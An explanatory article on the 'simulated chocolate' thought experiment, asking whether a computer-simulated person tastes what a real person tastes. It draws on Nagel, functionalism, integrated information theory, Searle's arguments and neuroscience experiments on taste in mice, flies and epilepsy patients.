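# Simulated chocolate: can a simulated experience match the real one?

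## What does the simulated chocolate case ask?

The simulated chocolate case is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Ada eats a piece of chocolate and says it tastes of chocolate. A computer then runs a detailed simulation of Ada eating a simulated piece, and the simulated person, Sim-Ada, says the same. The puzzle is whether Sim-Ada tastes anything and, if she does, whether she tastes what Ada tasted. The case is part of a wider disagreement over whether an experience depends only on how a system works or also on what the system is made of.

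### Nagel's chocolate bar

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel used a chocolate bar to introduce beginners to the relation between mind and brain. In *The Mind-Body Problem*, a chapter of his book *What Does It All Mean?* (1987), he describes what happens when someone eats it. The chocolate melts on her tongue and causes chemical changes in her taste buds, which send electrical impulses along the nerves to her brain. The impulses cause further changes there, and she tastes chocolate. Nagel then imagines a scientist removing the top of her skull and looking inside. The scientist sees a grey mass of neurons, and his instruments detect many kinds of physical processes, but he does not seem able to find the taste of chocolate among them. If he licked her brain, it probably would not taste of chocolate. Even if it did, he would have learned only how her brain tastes to other people, and his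 experience of the taste would still be separate from hers.

Nagel describes three responses. Dualists conclude that a person has a soul as well as a body, and that the taste belongs to the soul. Physicalists reply that the taste is a brain process, and that this should be no more surprising than the discovery that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Dual aspect theorists agree that the taste is in the brain but deny that it is merely physical. They think a single process has a physical side, which the scientist can observe, and a mental side, which only the eater experiences.

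Eleven years later, in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) returned to the example more hopefully. He imagined that people might one day understand the brain well enough to look at it and see it "as tasting chocolate", though he called this inconceivable at present. He also argued that the link between body and experience must be a necessary one. On this view, a normally working human body with no consciousness, which philosophers call a zombie, only seems possible because our concepts are inadequate.

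The scientist in these examples can examine a brain. In the simulated case, a computer calculates the brain, the tongue and the chocolate. The machine contains chips with changing voltages, and its memory holds numbers that stand for the firing of neurons or the sugar dissolved in saliva. Nagel's necessary link does not settle this case, because it ties experience to the physical properties of organisms, and the computer is not a physical copy of Ada. The older responses also need additions. A dualist has to say whether a soul could attach to a running program. A physicalist has to say which physical features of a tasting brain matter and whether a computer can have them. A dual aspect theorist has to say whether the computer's activity has an inner side and, if so, whether it resembles the one in Ada's head.

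The short story *Reinstalling Eden* describes a similar case. A simulated woman named Eve wakes on a simulated island, cracks a coconut and tastes it, and the narrator says her sensations are as real as the narrator's own. The story stipulates an answer to a question that the chocolate case leaves open.

### The vocabulary, applied to chocolate

The phenomenal character of Ada's experience, also called a quale (plural qualia), is what the chocolate is like for her, including the bitterness under the sweetness. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. Valence can apparently change while the flavour stays the same. By the tenth piece, Ada may recognise the same flavour but no longer enjoy it.

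A simulation is a computer process whose states stand for the states of another system and change as that system's states would. For example, a computer simulates the sugar on Ada's tongue if a number in its memory stands for the amount of sugar and falls as saliva would wash the sugar away. Something instantiates a property or process if it actually has that property or carries out that process. Ada's chocolate instantiates a sugar content that the simulated chocolate only represents. Both sides can agree that the computer represents Ada's tasting, but they disagree over whether it also instantiates a tasting. The best-known argument that it does not is John Searle's comparison with a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

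The step from representing an experience to having one is less simple than the storm example suggests. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) divide it into stages. In an external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for something else, as meteorologists read a model's variables as pressure and temperature. To implement a computation, the machine's physical states must follow the computation's transitions across the whole range of inputs, including inputs it never receives. If Sim-Ada had been given simulated cheese instead of the chocolate, a machine implementing the simulation would have computed her surprise, whereas a machine replaying a recording of the chocolate run would not. What Kanai and Ma call intrinsic realization also requires these states to be real causal divisions within the machine, not groupings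 imposed by an observer.

The substrate of a process is the physical material and machinery it runs on, which is neurons for Ada and silicon for Sim-Ada. According to Godfrey-Smith (2023), the sort of hardware a simulation with minds in it would need depends on whether the mental has "substrate independence".

Functionalism is the main theory in favour of such independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state is a mental state of a given type because of its role in the system, not its internal constitution. The role consists of causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. A crude functionalist account would therefore identify tasting chocolate as the state that cocoa on the tongue normally causes, and that produces the belief that one is eating chocolate, a wish for more, and remarks such as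 Ada's. On this account, whatever plays that role in Sim-Ada is her tasting of chocolate, whether it is made of silicon or anything else. Nagel had already objected to this treatment of pain. He granted that injury causes pain and pain causes yelling, but he held that pain also feels a certain way, and he did not believe that any system of causal relations captures that feeling.

Integrated information theory (IIT) also ties experience to causes, but in a different sense. It holds that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical system itself, measured by a quantity called phi. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025), the substrate of an experience must be a maximum of irreducible cause-effect power. Roughly, this means a set of parts whose effects on one another are greater than they would be if the set were cut into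 pieces. The theory identifies the quality of the experience with the structure of those effects. Ada's taste of chocolate would be such a structure among her neurons. The chips that simulate her neurons have their own causal structure, which depends on how engineers laid out the hardware and may not resemble hers at all.

### Equivalent at what level of detail?

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. Kanai and Ma put this in mathematical form. Let a system have a set of inner states, a function δ that takes the present state and an input to the next state, and a function o that takes each state to an output. If the system starts in state x and receives a sequence of inputs w, its output at the end is

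b(x, w) = o(δ*(x, w)),

where δ* means applying δ to the inputs one after another. States x and y are equivalent when b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every possible sequence w. Let the inputs be foods and questions and the outputs be spoken words. The definition then compares everything Ada would say in every possible conversation over every possible meal, and nothing else about her.

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they have the same pattern of causes and effects among their inner states, inputs and outputs, down to a stated level of detail. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies such a pattern by listing components, the possible states of each, the rules for how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components, and the rules for outputs. A second system shares the pattern if it can be divided into parts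 that correspond to the components and obey the same rules. Chalmers adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time, because a twin who is asleep does not share his experiences. By the same requirement, a Sim-Ada who has not yet bitten into anything is not functionally equivalent to Ada in mid-bite.

Comparing three candidates for Sim-Ada shows how much the case depends on the words "down to a stated level of detail."

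One candidate is a gigantic table that lists, for every possible history of foods and questions, what Ada would say next. No one could build it, but it is behaviourally equivalent to her, at least in speech. Another has a component for each of Ada's neurons and reproduces how the firing of each depends on the rest. The last works at the molecular level and tracks individual receptors, ion channels and transmitters.

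All of them give the same report when offered chocolate, but they differ in how they respond to interference. Suppose a surgeon silences some of the neurons on which Ada's sense of bitterness depends, and she complains that the chocolate has turned sickly. Silencing the counterparts of those neurons in the neuron-level system produces the same complaint, but the table has no such parts to silence. Or suppose Ada takes a drug that blocks one type of receptor. The molecular system contains the receptor and can compute what follows. The neuron-level system does not, so somebody would have to work out the drug's effect on firing and enter the result by hand. An exact match at the level of molecules guarantees that the neurons and words match too, but matching words do not guarantee a match at either of the other levels.

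Researchers who hope to copy brains have to choose how much detail to include. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say whole brain emulation aims for a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Koene, who works on such emulation, which level would be needed. The options ranged from molecules through the proteome (the brain's proteins) and the metabolome (the small molecules of its metabolism) to electrophysiology and networks of spiking neurons. The question dated back to a workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) well-known roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Muehlhauser deliberately set consciousness aside by asking only about a copy good enough to fill a person's social role. An answer would therefore establish how much detail Sim-Ada needs to pass for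 Ada at dinner. A different level might determine the taste, if any level does.

Chalmers proposes a level fine enough to determine the system's behavioural dispositions, and thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for the brain. Leaving the level unstated lets either side win the argument too easily. A critic of functionalism can point to the table and say that the functions match but the taste is missing, which many functionalists would grant. A functionalist faced with an apparent difference in taste can keep replying that the match was too coarse and asking for a finer one, until only another biological brain would qualify. Kanai and Ma call that duplication, and hardly anyone except a dualist doubts that a duplicate of Ada would taste chocolate. The interesting claims lie between these extremes, so Sim-Ada matches Ada neuron for neuron unless a variant of the case changes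 the level.

Finally, phenomenal equivalence is sameness of phenomenal character. Ada and Sim-Ada are phenomenally equivalent if what it is like to taste the chocolate is the same for both. They can each have their own experience, as two people eating from one bar do. The central question, which this definition leaves open, is whether functional equivalence at some level guarantees phenomenal equivalence.

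### Presence, sameness and knowledge

"Is the simulated taste real?" combines at least three questions: whether Sim-Ada tastes anything, whether she tastes the same thing as Ada, and whether anyone could know.

Doubts about whether she tastes anything draw on what Chalmers calls absent qualia, where a system has the right organisation but no experience. McDermott explains that because computational models deal with inputs, outputs and computations, it seems natural at first sight to think a computer could make all of a person's sensory discriminations and experience nothing.

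Even if Sim-Ada has an experience, it may not be the same as Ada's. Philosophers usually illustrate this possibility with inverted qualia, where someone sorts and names colours as others do but sees red the way others see blue. Similarly, simulated chocolate might give Sim-Ada the experience Ada gets from caramel, and she would call it "chocolate" because she learned that word for it in her simulated upbringing. The two experiences could also match in flavour but differ in how pleasant they are, although that difference would be hard to reconcile with Ada and Sim-Ada reaching for a second piece equally eagerly.

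Knowing whether Sim-Ada tastes chocolate would take evidence, and her own testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan imagines a twin of Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who founded IIT, with a digital simulation for a brain. Because the twin's inner workings are functionally equivalent to Tononi's, the same chains of cause and effect lead him to say he is certain that he is conscious. Sim-Ada will likewise say that she tastes chocolate whether or not she does. There is no obvious test to use instead. Albantakis holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Applying such a theory to Sim-Ada assumes that it covers her.

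Even if nobody could know what Sim-Ada tastes, it doesn't follow that she tastes nothing. Any answer could still be true, unless there is no fact about what she tastes. The claim that there is no such fact is the last of four positions people can take on the question.

| Answer | What it claims about Sim-Ada | Kind of view |
|---|---|---|
| Same taste | She tastes what Ada tastes, because she has the same organisation | Functionalism; also the view that laws of nature tie experience to organisation |
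| Different taste | Her organisation gives her some experience, but her substrate affects its quality | Views that allow inverted qualia |
| No taste | She processes and reports, and experiences nothing | Biological naturalism; IIT, for conventional computers |
| No further fact | Once we know how she works and responds, nothing about her taste remains to be found out | Deflationary views, including logical behaviourism |

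Chalmers defends the lawlike form of the same-taste answer. He accepts that a functional copy without experience is conceivable, but thinks our world contains none. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) contrasts two predictions about what would happen to a person's experience if engineers replaced their neurons one by one with electronic equivalents. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggests that it would not change, while Searle maintains that it would gradually vanish.

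The views that deny that she tastes the chocolate do so for different reasons. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalists hold that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate, whereas IIT bases it on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply IIT to a stored-program computer and conclude that it could be functionally equivalent to another system without being phenomenally equivalent to it. Their objection is to how such a computer is built, so it might not apply to a machine built differently.

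Logical behaviourists took a statement about someone's mental state to mean the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. On this view, it is correct to say that Sim-Ada tastes chocolate, but the sentence describes only her dispositions and nothing further that she might have or lack.

### Real and simulated, eater and eaten

The case changes both the eater and the food, but each can be changed separately. Nobody disputes the taste when the real Ada eats real chocolate. If experimenters give the real Ada simulated chocolate, say by stimulating her tongue or nerves with no food present, they can ask her what she tastes, and experiments of this kind have begun. If she reports chocolate, there is little reason to doubt her, since she is tasting it with the same brain as always.

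In another version of the case, chemical sensors analyse a real piece of chocolate, and their readings drive Sim-Ada's simulated tongue. Real chocolate then helps cause her states, as it does Ada's, and any remaining doubt about whether their experiences match concerns the machine that runs her.

The case where person and chocolate are both simulated is the hard one, because there is no human taster whose word we already accept and no real cocoa causing the experience. Someone who denies that Sim-Ada tastes chocolate may be objecting to either absence, and the variant with the sensors helps to tell which. If they think real chocolate would restore the taste, their objection is to what she was in contact with. If they think it would make no difference, their objection is to the computer, or to the idea that a computed process could be a taste at all.

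## Can there be a taste of chocolate without chocolate?

### From the mouth to the brain

Chocolate has little flavour until it melts. Cocoa butter melts just below body temperature, so the piece in Ada's mouth soon softens, and its sugar and bitter cocoa compounds dissolve in her saliva. Some cells in her taste buds have receptors for sweet substances, and others have receptors for bitter ones. When enough molecules bind to a cell's receptors, the cell excites the nerve fibres that run from the tongue to the brainstem.

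From there the human pathway continues to a taste area in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary gustatory cortex. This lies in the insula, a region of cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain. According to the review *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses*, the rodent pathway has an extra stop in the brainstem, which also sends taste signals to areas involved in emotion and appetite. The two routes end in the same part of the cortex, so experiments on mice are relevant to Ada.

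The brain receives only nerve activity by this route, not sugar, and the activity can be the same whatever triggered it. The review *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes experiments in which researchers gave the sweet-sensitive cells of mice a receptor for a tasteless synthetic opiate. The mice were then attracted to the opiate. Mice whose sweet-sensitive cells had a receptor for a bitter substance were attracted to that too. Their behaviour depended on which cells responded, not on which molecule triggered the response. However, some taste cells respond to several kinds of substance, and researchers still debate how the nerves convey the quality of a taste.

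Ada needs smell to tell chocolate from sweetened coffee, because both taste sweet and bitter. As she chews and swallows, vapour from the melting chocolate rises from the back of her mouth into her nose, where it reaches the same receptors as the air she sniffs. She experiences this smell as a flavour in her mouth, but most of it disappears if she pinches her nose. *Augmented reality flavor* describes a system that combines odours with images of drinks to suggest flavours, and concludes that smell contributes greatly to flavour.

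Other nerves carry information about touch and temperature, such as how smooth the chocolate is and how it melts. These senses are hard to separate in ordinary eating. Karceski (2017) notes in *Taste, Smell, and the Insular Cortex* that even a little liquid in the mouth stimulates smell, and that harsh substances also stimulate the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face and mouth.

Taste, smell and texture come together in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Activity there reflects how rewarding a food is and changes with hunger, so it has more to do with valence than with telling flavours apart. Hunger can also alter taste without affecting the tongue. In *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, researchers switched on neurons that promote hunger in mice, which changed how the mice responded to sweet and bitter. Recordings from the taste nerves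 showed no difference, so the change must have happened in the brain. The gut also contributes. According to the review *The Insula and Taste Learning*, mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because their bodies register the calories.

Finally, Ada recognises the combination from earlier chocolate and says what it is.

Engineers building Sim-Ada could simulate the chocolate, the saliva and the receptors, and calculate how the nerves would respond. Or they could leave out the chocolate and supply the right nerve activity directly. The second method needs less chemistry, but the engineers would have to know the pattern of activity in every nerve involved, including those for smell, touch and temperature, and how each pattern changes as the chocolate melts. Either method would also need the brain areas that receive these signals, Ada's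 memories of chocolate, and enough of her body to make her hungry or full.

### Fooling the tongue and the nose

Experimenters have tried something like the second method on real tasters, intervening at different points along the route.

The "e-Taste" interface, described by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) in *A sensor-actuator–coupled gustatory interface chemically connecting virtual and real environments*, acts on the tongue. Sensors measure taste chemicals in a liquid sample and send the readings wirelessly to a device in the user's mouth. According to Verdict Foodservice, small pumps there release a gel containing glucose for sweet, citric acid for sour, sodium chloride for salty, magnesium chloride for bitter and glutamate for savoury (umami). Science News' *Squirty gels bring the taste of cake and coffee to virtual reality* reports that mixtures of these can mimic flavours from cake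 to coffee.

The device replaces the food but keeps much of its chemistry, so a user who tastes sweetness has real glucose on her tongue. If Ada used it to taste a distant chocolate, the mixture could reproduce some of the sweetness and bitterness, but none of the five substances would supply the aroma.

*E-Taste* describes an earlier device with a similar name that uses no chemicals. It stimulates the tongue with electric current and with heating and cooling. Sour, salty and bitter sensations came mostly from the current, and sweet, spicy and minty ones mostly from the changes in temperature. A person can therefore taste sweetness without sugar, although sweetness alone is far from the taste of chocolate.

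In *Virtual chocolate* (Zholzhanova, Debattista and colleagues, 2025), some participants ate real chocolate, while others wore virtual-reality headsets and mimed eating virtual pieces, with or without a chocolate scent. Hawkes Learning's *Can VR Trick Your Senses?*, a teaching case based on the study, describes a participant who mimes eating nine chocolates. People who ate real chocolate enjoyed it less as they went on, while enjoyment of virtual chocolate stayed the same. Those who had virtual chocolate, especially with the scent, were more likely to choose chocolate over a banana afterwards.

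The steady enjoyment suggests that something was missing from the virtual chocolate. Pleasure in a food normally falls with repetition, as Ada's does by the tenth piece, but the participants in headsets had no taste or texture to grow tired of. Adding the scent did not make the virtual scene feel more real, and some people found it frustrating to smell chocolate they could not taste. There is no sign that the participants tasted chocolate, although they enjoyed and wanted it.

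Van der Laan et al. (2026) later gave people a virtual supermarket with food smells and measured their craving and saliva. Here too, the virtual food had a weaker effect, making people crave it less strongly than they did in real life. Saliva did not differ clearly between the two settings, but the results did not show that it was the same in both.

### Sweet and bitter from a beam of light

Experiments on the cortex bypass the mouth and nose. The most thorough are in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, by Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015). In mice, sweet and bitter substances activate separate fields of the insula about 2 millimetres apart. Peng and colleagues used a virus to give neurons in one field or the other a light-sensitive channel, so that a laser shining through an implanted fibre or tube could make them fire. This technique is called optogenetics.

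They first let mice wander between two chambers and turned on the light in only one. Thirteen mice with the channel in the sweet field came to prefer the lit chamber, and fifteen mice with the channel in the bitter field came to avoid it. Light had no such effect on control mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent protein instead of the channel.

In the next tests, the spout delivered plain water. Thirsty mice largely stopped licking when the laser stimulated their bitter field. With a strong beam, some gagged and tried to clean their mouths, as if to remove something bitter. Mice that were no longer very thirsty licked much more when each lick switched on the sweet field. The results were similar in mice that lacked a protein called TRPM5 and so had never tasted sweet or bitter, which suggests that the animals did not have to learn these responses.

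However, a mouse might lick eagerly because the light makes it feel good in some general way, not because it tastes something sweet. *The Insula and Taste Learning* raises the possibility that the light also activated nearby areas concerned with pleasure or the state of the gut.

Peng and colleagues designed another experiment to separate sweetness from pleasantness. They trained mice to lick when they tasted either a bitter substance or weak salt, and to hold back when they tasted a sweetener. Mice like weak salt and dislike bitter, so they could not do the task by judging pleasantness alone. Eight mice then received bitter, sweet and salty samples, with light on the sweet field during some of the salty ones. The mice licked for salt alone but held back when the light came on, as they did for the sweetener, even though they had never been trained with the light.

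A reversed version of the experiment makes it less likely that the mice stopped licking merely because the light made the salt taste strange and confused them. Mice that had learned to lick for bitter and hold back for sweet and salt began licking for salt when the light activated their bitter field, which confusion would not explain. Neither version is conclusive alone, since bitter was the only unpleasant taste in the reversed task and those mice could have relied on unpleasantness. Together, though, the results are hard to explain unless the light stood in for a particular taste.

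The researchers also silenced each field with a drug. With the bitter field silenced, mice had trouble recognising bitter substances but still recognised sweet ones, and silencing the sweet field had the opposite effect. Their abilities returned when the drug wore off. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Scientists Turn Tastes On and Off*, Charles Zuker, who led the laboratory, summed up the work by saying that "taste is all in the brain". That goes a little further than the data, because a mouse can only show which taste it would group the light with, not describe the experience the light produces.

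### What people report

People can describe a taste of chocolate that occurs without chocolate, and doctors sometimes have a reason to ask about such sensations before epilepsy surgery. They may place electrodes deep in a patient's brain to find where seizures begin and to identify tissue to spare. They pass small currents through the electrodes and ask what the patient notices.

Mazzola and colleagues (2017), whose study Karceski summarises, collected results for 221 patients whose insula was stimulated at a French hospital between 1997 and 2015. The currents ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 milliamperes and lasted less than five seconds. Of 651 stimulations, 550 produced a response, mostly sensations such as pain, warmth or tingling. Only 15 produced a taste and 6 a smell, according to the review *Uncovering Interoceptive Human Insular Lobe Function through Intraoperative Cortical Stimulation*. Most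 of the tastes were unpleasant. Patients called them metallic, acidic, salty or just nasty, and many had trouble saying whether they were tasting or smelling.

Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) applied stricter rules in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*. They counted a sensation only if the patient reported it during real stimulation but not during a sham, if it returned when they stimulated the same site again, and if it grew stronger with the current. Tastes and smells were still rare, occurring at 7 of 342 electrode pairs, in 6 of 50 people. But the sham trials make it unlikely that these patients were just reporting what they thought the doctors expected.

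None of this resembles chocolate, probably because of the method. When Ada eats, she excites particular neurons in a particular order, whereas an electrode excites everything near it at once. Still, stimulating other parts of the brain has occasionally produced quite specific smells. *Stimulating and Recording Brain Signals in an Olfactory Context* reports on four patients, one of whom smelled spinach when doctors stimulated his amygdala. *Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* describes older work on the thalamus in which patients smelled burnt rubber, hay or cloves, and one noticed a vague odour that reminded him of South Dakota.

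If a current can produce the smell of cloves with no cloves in the room, there is no obvious reason why a sufficiently precise pattern of stimulation could not produce the flavour of chocolate. The obstacle seems to be the number of neurons that someone would have to control. But the subjects in all these experiments had living brains, and Sim-Ada does not. The experiments show that a taste can occur without the food, but not that it can occur without a living brain.

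### A fruit fly's brain in a computer

The nearest thing to a simulated taster is a simulation of an adult fruit fly's central brain, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The model had about 127,400 neurons and some 50 million connections. It was based on a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections, which other researchers had made from electron microscope images.

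Each simulated neuron follows the same simple rules, known as a leaky integrate-and-fire model. Its voltage v and its incoming signal g change over time as

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The first equation raises the voltage when there is input and returns it towards V when there is not, at a speed set by T (20 milliseconds). The second makes the input, g, fade at a speed set by τ (5 milliseconds). Whenever a neuron fires, g jumps in every neuron it connects to. The jump is larger if the two share more synapses, and negative if the firing neuron's chemical transmitter is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The researchers took nearly all these values from earlier measurements and models, and were free to adjust only the strength of a single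 synapse.

To give the model sugar, the researchers made its sugar-sensing neurons fire. They started at the nerves and simulated no sugar or mouthparts, like the engineers who leave out Sim-Ada's chocolate. Activity spread through the network and reached several motor neurons that a real fly uses to feed. One of these, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on how a fly's brain is wired.

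Shiu and colleagues then intervened in the model and in living flies, much as the imagined surgeon did with Ada and Sim-Ada. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and found 11 that should make the proboscis extend. When they used light to activate the neurons in real flies, 10 of those 11 types made the proboscis extend, as did only 4 of the other 95. The model's predictions about silencing neurons were also fairly accurate. It identified six types that a fly should need to extend its proboscis to water, and silencing five of them in real flies reduced the response.

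The model also helped correct a belief about a poorly understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to weak salt, but in the simulation they inhibited MN9. When the researchers activated these neurons in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar, but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with the experiments. The figure falls to 84 per cent without the test of 106 types, where most of the correct predictions were that nothing would happen.

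The simulation is still much simpler than a fly's brain. It ignores the shapes of neurons and the direct electrical connections between them. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. This is probably why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over long distances. It missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides.

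The simulation also leaves out hunger. In a real fly, hunger adjusts the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they connect to, so a starved fly and a full one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. The simulated fly has no such states, so it always responds to sugar the same way. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* ran similar whole-brain simulations and found a further limit. Stimulating the taste neurons activated many of the neurons one step further in, but only a minority of those at the next step. Some of the silent neurons probably need other signals to arrive along with the taste. A real fly at a ripe fruit gets such signals, but a simulated brain given only sugar does not.

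The model also stops at the motor neurons. When a real fly extends its proboscis, it touches the food, and the contact changes the signals its taste neurons send. To reproduce that loop, a simulation would need a body that moves and something for the body to touch.

Shiu and colleagues claim only that their model predicts which neurons fire and which movements follow, not that the simulated fly tastes sugar. A functionalist could say that the model is still too coarse to have experiences, and a biological naturalist would not expect it to have any. It is also uncertain whether real flies experience anything. The model does show that a computer can reproduce part of the causal route from a taste neuron to a feeding movement accurately enough for biologists to learn from it.

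### A latte that does not taste right

In an essay reprinted in the Taipei Times, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano imagined a much more advanced simulation. A clinic scans your brain and recreates your mind in a virtual New York. The simulated you stops at a café and sips a latte, and "it does not taste right." The simulated body has no stomach, so the drink does not seem to reach one. Your fingertips are smooth because the programmers left out fingerprints to save memory. You can hold your breath without getting dizzy because the simulated city has no oxygen.

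In the story, the brain is copied well but the rest of the world is copied crudely. Suppose the engineers behind Sim-Ada take the same shortcuts. If they leave out the aroma, she will say that the chocolate is sweet and bitter but otherwise bland, as though she had a cold. If its texture never changes, she may call it waxy. If they leave out her stomach and her sense of fullness, she may eat twenty pieces and say that the last was as good as the first. She can notice these faults because she has Ada's memories of chocolate, and the signals reaching her brain do not match them.

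The engineers could use her complaints to improve the simulation, adding aroma until she said it was right.

Mistakes inside the brain model would be harder to find. Suppose the engineers make part of Sim-Ada's gustatory cortex respond too weakly to bitterness. If she uses the same neurons to remember how bitter chocolate should be, her memory of the bitterness will be weaker too. The taste may still match her memory, and she may say that the chocolate tastes as it always did. The engineers would do better to compare her with Ada. They could offer both women a series of chocolates with increasing amounts of cocoa and ask each to say when the bitterness becomes too much. If Ada stops at the fourth piece and Sim-Ada at the seventh, something is wrong with the model, even if Sim-Ada is satisfied with the taste.

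In all these cases Sim-Ada works differently from Ada, so even a functionalist would expect their experiences of taste to differ. These cases don't show whether the taste could differ if the two worked exactly alike, which is the question behind thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips. They also don't settle whether the simulated chocolate is real chocolate for her. Graziano assumes that the person in the café has experiences, and the bad latte doesn't test this, because a simulation that felt nothing would also lack a stomach and would make the same complaint.

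## Is a simulated taste only a description of a taste?

The American philosopher John Searle spent much of his career attacking the assumption Graziano makes about the person in the café. On Searle's view, a computer running the story would contain a very detailed description of a person drinking coffee, but no actual person drinking it.

### Searle's storm

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) criticised programs much simpler than Sim-Ada. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written them to simulate the human ability to understand stories. Searle used them as his example, but he meant his argument to cover any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. He argued that we have no more reason to expect simulated understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched.

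1. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet.
2. This is because the simulation reproduces only the storm's formal structure, the pattern in which one state follows another, and not the power of water to wet things.
3. A simulation of a mental process likewise reproduces only formal structure.
4. A taste is more than formal structure. It depends on what the physical processes in a brain can cause.
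5. So a simulation of Ada tasting chocolate is not a taste of chocolate.

The storm example supports the first two premises, which hardly anyone disputes. Functionalists reject the fourth premise, and the example gives them no reason to accept it, because everyone already agreed that rain is made of water.

Searle supports the fourth premise in other ways. He compares the mind to lactation and photosynthesis, biological processes that depend on particular chemistry. A computer can simulate every step of either without producing milk or sugar. In his thought experiment now known as the Chinese room, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters to one another, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is running the program, but he does not understand Chinese. Similarly, somebody who had never eaten chocolate could work through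 Sim-Ada's program with pencil and paper and write down "it tastes of chocolate" without tasting anything.

The usual reply is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, instructions and paper. Nobody expects the man alone to understand it, just as nobody expects a single neuron in Ada's brain to taste chocolate. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese.

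One version of the example is close to Sim-Ada. In it, the program copies the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man follows the program by turning valves in a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse. Searle claims that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the sequence of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. He does not say what that power is. He thinks a machine could have it, but not merely by running a program.

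### A thirsty heap of beer cans

Two years later Searle used a bodily sensation as his example instead of understanding. *The Myth of the Computer*, published in the New York Review of Books in April 1982, reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thought the book mainly aimed to advance the theory that minds just are computer programs of certain kinds.

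Searle asks the reader to imagine a program that simulates thirst and prints a request for a drink. He then imagines running it on millions of old beer cans, connected by levers and powered by windmills. Each time a neuron would fire in a thirsty person's brain, one can bangs into another, and at the end a can pops up reading "I am thirsty". Searle expects the reader to agree that this machine is not thirsty in the way a person is.

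Anyone who thinks that a neuron-level simulation of Ada on silicon chips would taste chocolate has to say the same about a suitable arrangement of beer cans. Many functionalists accept this. They point out that the brain Nagel's scientist examined also looked like an unlikely place for an experience of taste, yet the experience occurred there.

The example also leads readers to picture a machine that is much too small. Ada has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a few million cans would not be enough. If the cans took one second to copy each millisecond of her brain's activity, they would need nearly three hours to simulate a ten-second bite. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about a machine that large and slow.

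In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted that he and Hofstadter had misquoted Searle as writing "a few slips of paper", but denied doing so deliberately. The wording matters because the idea that slips of paper could help to understand Chinese is easier to dismiss if there are only a few of them than if there is a library of them.

### Who decides what a computer is computing?

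Searle later thought he had conceded too much in his earlier argument by treating a program's formal structure as a feature of the machine. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he accepts that computers can simulate the operations of the brain in the same sense that they simulate weather systems or the New York stock market. A digital computer can run anything that can be specified precisely enough as a series of steps. But he denies that computation is a physical property that scientists could discover in the brain.

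A reply on the letters pages of the New York Review of Books sets out the same position. An object is a symbol only if some agent uses it as one, or could. If computing means manipulating symbols, whether something is a computer also depends on how someone could use or describe it. People can assign 0s and 1s to the states of almost anything, including molecules, solar systems and beer cans, so almost anything qualifies. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

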